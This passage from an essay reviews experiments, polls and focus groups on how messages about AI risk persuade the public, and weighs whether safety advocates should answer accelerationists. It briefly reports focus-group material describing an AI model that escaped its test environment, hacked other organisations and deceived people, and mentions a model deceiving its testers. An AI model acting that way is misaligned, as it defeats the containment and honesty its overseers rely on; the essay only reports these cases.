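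| Machines may rightly take humanity's place | Value | Ask listeners whether they share it |

Research on attention should apply fairly well to AI, because appearing on a popular programme enlarges a speaker's audience whether or not they are right. Research on corrections applies mainly to claims about history and other checkable facts.

People can also change their minds about policy, at least briefly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,406 people talked with an AI that either argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, or discussed something unrelated. One open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. But when the researchers had AI covertly promote a view over eight weeks, it had little effect. People in a survey have agreed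 to spend several minutes on one subject, which they seldom do when they scroll past a post. The experiments on AI risk mostly resemble the survey, so their effects may shrink in ordinary life.

AI safety advocates also start with the advantage that much of the public already shares their concerns. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities of Americans across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Yet in another survey, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters. Unlike anti-vaccine campaigners, who have to change most people's opinions, AI safety advocates may gain more by persuading people who already agree with them that the issue is urgent.

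### Messages about AI risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

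Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from present harms, as Citation Needed and others complain. They found no consistent sign of it. In one experiment, people who had read about catastrophe seemed to rate the impact of present harms slightly lower, but the result did not recur in the next, larger experiment. Readers can apparently worry about both, though legislators might still neglect one because they have time for only a few bills.

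Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is a poor theme for reaching the public. Their method supports a narrower conclusion because it forces people to choose between messages. A message can rank last and still make people more worried than they were before, as Hoes and Gilardi found. The ranking matters most to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement.

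A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other organisations and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The consultants report that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

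The consultants were looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and do not say how many people took part. They also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Participants had supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An advocate who wants companies to report dangerous incidents may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world.

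### When people also hear the other side

The best experiment on competing messages is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026). In late 2024, they assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either a statement by an invented politician or nothing. The optimistic politician promised that AI and automation would bring higher productivity and new jobs, and that the government would promote these technologies. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one presented both possibilities, and promised to promote the technologies and protect workers.

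Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how the statements changed these figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No reliable change |

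The optimistic statement was the closest thing to accelerationism in these experiments. It had a small effect, and only on people who started out pessimistic; optimists had little room to become more optimistic. People who read both cases wanted more intervention than people who read neither, which should reassure advocates who are nervous about sharing a stage with opponents. But they were less willing to sign a petition, perhaps because a fair account of the uncertainty gives people little reason to act quickly.

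About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The statements were about jobs, so the results may not hold for arguments about extinction.

Objections to an argument may weaken it more when nobody answers them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small poll in which 40 people read an argument that AI threatens humanity, with counter-arguments listed underneath. Afterwards, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and seven raised it. A later poll of 500 people left out the counter-arguments, and 20% raised their estimate while 15% lowered it. However, AI Impacts calls the polls casual and did not randomly assign people between them.

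The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter suggested this was because it cited experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, when the participants' own estimates already averaged 24%. Advocates who cite surveys of researchers could make the same mistake.

Audiences may react differently when a speaker answers objections. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counter-arguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if companies carried on largely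 unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The event had no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to hear about extinction. Some may also have felt obliged to agree with the speaker after listening for an hour. These factors are less likely to explain the difference between newcomers and experts, since both groups attended the same event and began with similar estimates.

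No published experiment seems to have tested a reply to an accelerationist. A researcher could run one cheaply by playing one group an accelerationist's argument, a second group the argument followed by a reply, and a third group something unrelated. Until somebody does, advice about particular situations has to combine findings from research on different topics.

### A mocking post with few readers

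Suppose an anonymous account posts a joke about cowardly "doomers", and 400 people see it. A well-known safety researcher is tempted to share it with a withering comment, which would show it to 5,000 more. By the break-even calculation for debates, the comment would have to remove about 93% of the joke's effect on each reader to offset the larger audience. The researcher's followers are probably harder to win over than the joke's usual readers, so the real danger may be smaller. But the researcher would still gain very little by giving the account the attention it wanted.

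The researcher can ignore the joke or reply beneath it, where most people who read the reply will already have seen the joke. If the same claim keeps appearing, a page that answers it without naming the account would help people who search for the claim.

No one can know in advance which joke will grow. E/acc also began as a half-serious post with a small audience. If its critics had stayed completely silent, it might have had slightly fewer early followers, but Marc Andreessen would still have joined its voice chats.

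### A debate on a large podcast

A podcast with a million listeners invites the same researcher to debate a famous accelerationist. Many listeners will know little about either position, and the Harvard results suggest that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but the accelerationist may persuade them just as easily as the researcher.

The most likely result is a modest rise in support for regulation, as with the balanced statement, and a stronger impression that many people share the accelerationist's view. If the researcher wants listeners to write to their representatives, a solo interview might work better, because hearing both sides made people less willing to sign a petition. However, producers often prefer an argument and may not offer a solo interview.

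The decision also depends on what the host would do if the researcher declined. If the accelerationist would appear anyway, the researcher has good reason to accept, because listeners would otherwise hear only one side. If the episode would not happen without the researcher, the decision is less clear. Schmid and Betsch would advise a scientist to decline if a vaccine denier's appearance depended on the scientist taking part. But doctors and health ministries already speak for vaccination, whereas AI safety researchers have fewer ways to reach a million people.

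The AI Impacts poll is a practical reason to care about the format. A researcher should ask for enough time to answer objections, and may do better by answering two of them properly than by listing ten dangers. This advice is very uncertain, because listeners to a long debate may respond mainly to which guest they like.

### A minister who repeats the argument

Suppose a minister says that safety rules would let China win the race to build advanced AI. The minister already has the country's attention, so silence would achieve almost nothing. The audience for a reply is mostly undecided officials, legislators and journalists, along with voters who follow the news.

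The argument has influential supporters. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, defence technology companies such as Palantir and Scale AI cited China when pressing for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The Trump administration wrote in its AI plan, quoted by ArcaMax, that to keep the lead, American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". One person ArcaMax interviewed accepted that the competition is real but said that politicians use it to justify other policies, which need defending on their own merits.

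That is probably the best approach for a critic too, because many voters care about the race. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the US to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results are compatible, since someone can want the US to win and still want AI to be regulated. A critic who dismisses the race will annoy voters who would have accepted stricter rules.

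Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so a critic who proposes one would answer their objection.

One speech by the minister probably changes public opinion little, judging by the small and short-lived effect of the optimistic politician's statement. But a real minister can repeat the argument every week and persuade colleagues whom no survey covers. How much a critic's reply influences those colleagues is unknown, and they may pay more attention to elections. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He kept campaigning on AI safety and won his race for the state Senate. His win may reassure other Republicans more than any rebuttal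 would.

### A private talk with an undecided engineer

If someone who works on AI safety invites a friend to lunch, and that friend is an engineer at an AI company who is unsure whether the dangers are real, the conversation reaches only one person. But the engineer may help decide how a powerful system works, or may later speak up as Jacob Coxon did.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. The least worried tended to know the least about safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

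People who already worry about AI are more likely to study safety, which could produce the pattern on its own, so it doesn't show that reading more would persuade the engineer. Field also had participants read a short passage, such as an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages clearly changed their opinions. The experts at Harvard did not become more worried either.

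These results suggest that the friend should not open with a lecture. Some of Field's participants had specific complaints. One disliked treating an extrapolated trend line as evidence, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In a conversation, the friend can answer the engineer's own complaint, and the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories worked by answering each believer's own reasons. Field also cites earlier interviews in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other researchers to philosophical arguments. An experiment in which a model deceived its testers may therefore interest the engineer more than a thought experiment.

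The two may also agree more than they expect. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Only about one in ten people responded, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to, so engineers in general may be more sceptical.

A conversation with a friend seems the most promising of the four cases, but no experiment has tested such a conversation with an AI engineer. The friend could also come away less worried, which would be a good result if the engineer has the better evidence.

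### AI safety as the fringe movement

AI safety advocates have themselves received most of these responses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that traced fears of extinction to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture" and cited critics who thought they sounded more like religion than research. A week earlier, Nature's editors had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In the backlash of September 2026, opponents called AI safety a "doomer cult".

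Some critics on the left use the word "cult" for both camps. In her September 2026 article, Maréchal groups the people building AI with effective altruists and rationalists, a community that tries to reason without bias and has long worried about AI. She also changed her mind in the same way as the doubtful Effective Altruism Forum member. Until 2025 she saw no point in "debating kooks", but she now thinks people must confront these beliefs because "the kooks are now in power".

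In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) argues that warnings of extinction hide a reactionary political project. She asks why companies that fear extinction don't simply shut down their systems. That is a good question for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has less force against researchers who don't build AI and have asked the companies to stop. Other critics look for psychological motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes a speaker who blames the warnings on men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Even if that were true of every advocate, it would not show that the machines are safe. Likewise, the forum member who suspected e/acc of motivated reasoning did not thereby show that e/acc is wrong.

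Opponents of AI safety can no longer realistically ignore it, because heads of leading AI companies repeat its warnings. Calling it a cult might put off people who know nothing about it, since stigma works mainly on onlookers, but insults can also make their target famous.

A congressional primary in New York shows how that might happen. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who wanted to regulate AI. Axios reports that he gained national prominence as the group's top target. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

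Calvin has an obvious interest in that explanation. Rogelberg reports that groups favouring regulation also spent $19 million supporting Bores, which could explain his rise even if there was no backlash. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and promised to pursue much the same agenda, so Leading the Future gained little on policy even though its target lost.

Opponents might do better to adopt the popular part of the programme. The Engagious participants supported measures such as government testing and incident reports even if they did not fear a catastrophe. A government that introduced those measures could satisfy many of these participants, and advocates of a complete halt might then find it harder to gather support. The European elections give reason to doubt that this would work, but there is no long-established AI safety party that voters could prefer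 to a party adopting its policies.

Opponents can also draw a fair criticism from this research. AI Impacts included a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music, and people found it about as compelling as the real arguments about danger. A message can evidently impress people without giving them a good reason to believe it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children partly to build support for rules against other risks. An advocate who worries about all of these can do that honestly, but one who cares only about extinction would be giving people a reason other than the real one, and anyone who found out could fairly suspect a hidden agenda.

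### Campaigns that may defeat their own aims

The two camps also help each other. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the industry created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for AI laws. Axios says the industry's spending has made AI a more visible issue for voters. If both are right, the campaign for regulation provoked a well-funded opponent, whose spending then drew attention to regulation.

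Warnings about AI might also speed up its development by making it sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction causes increases in hype and investment or merely coincides with them. Investors had plenty of other reasons to notice AI once ChatGPT succeeded. There is better evidence that concern about safety has created competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of disagreements about safety, and their company now builds some of the most capable models in the world.

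*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a post written as a joke, takes the idea further. It points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power more effectively than statistics could win them back. The post argues that accelerationists who rush ahead without precautions risk a similar disaster, followed by decades of restrictions, so they should accept some safety rules now. Supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, may be preventing the small disasters that would frighten the public into agreeing with them.

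The author disowns the argument at the end and warns against treating AI safety as a game. The advice to accelerationists is still reasonable, and one commenter who recognised the joke agreed with it. Accelerationists can openly support precautions and benefit from them even if no disaster was coming, because customers prefer products they trust.

The advice to safety advocates is much worse, because they would have to let people come to harm for a political effect that might never arrive. They also believe that the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. They can't count on the public to notice a smaller one either. Most people in the Engagious focus groups learned that an AI had escaped and hacked other organisations only because the person running the group told them.
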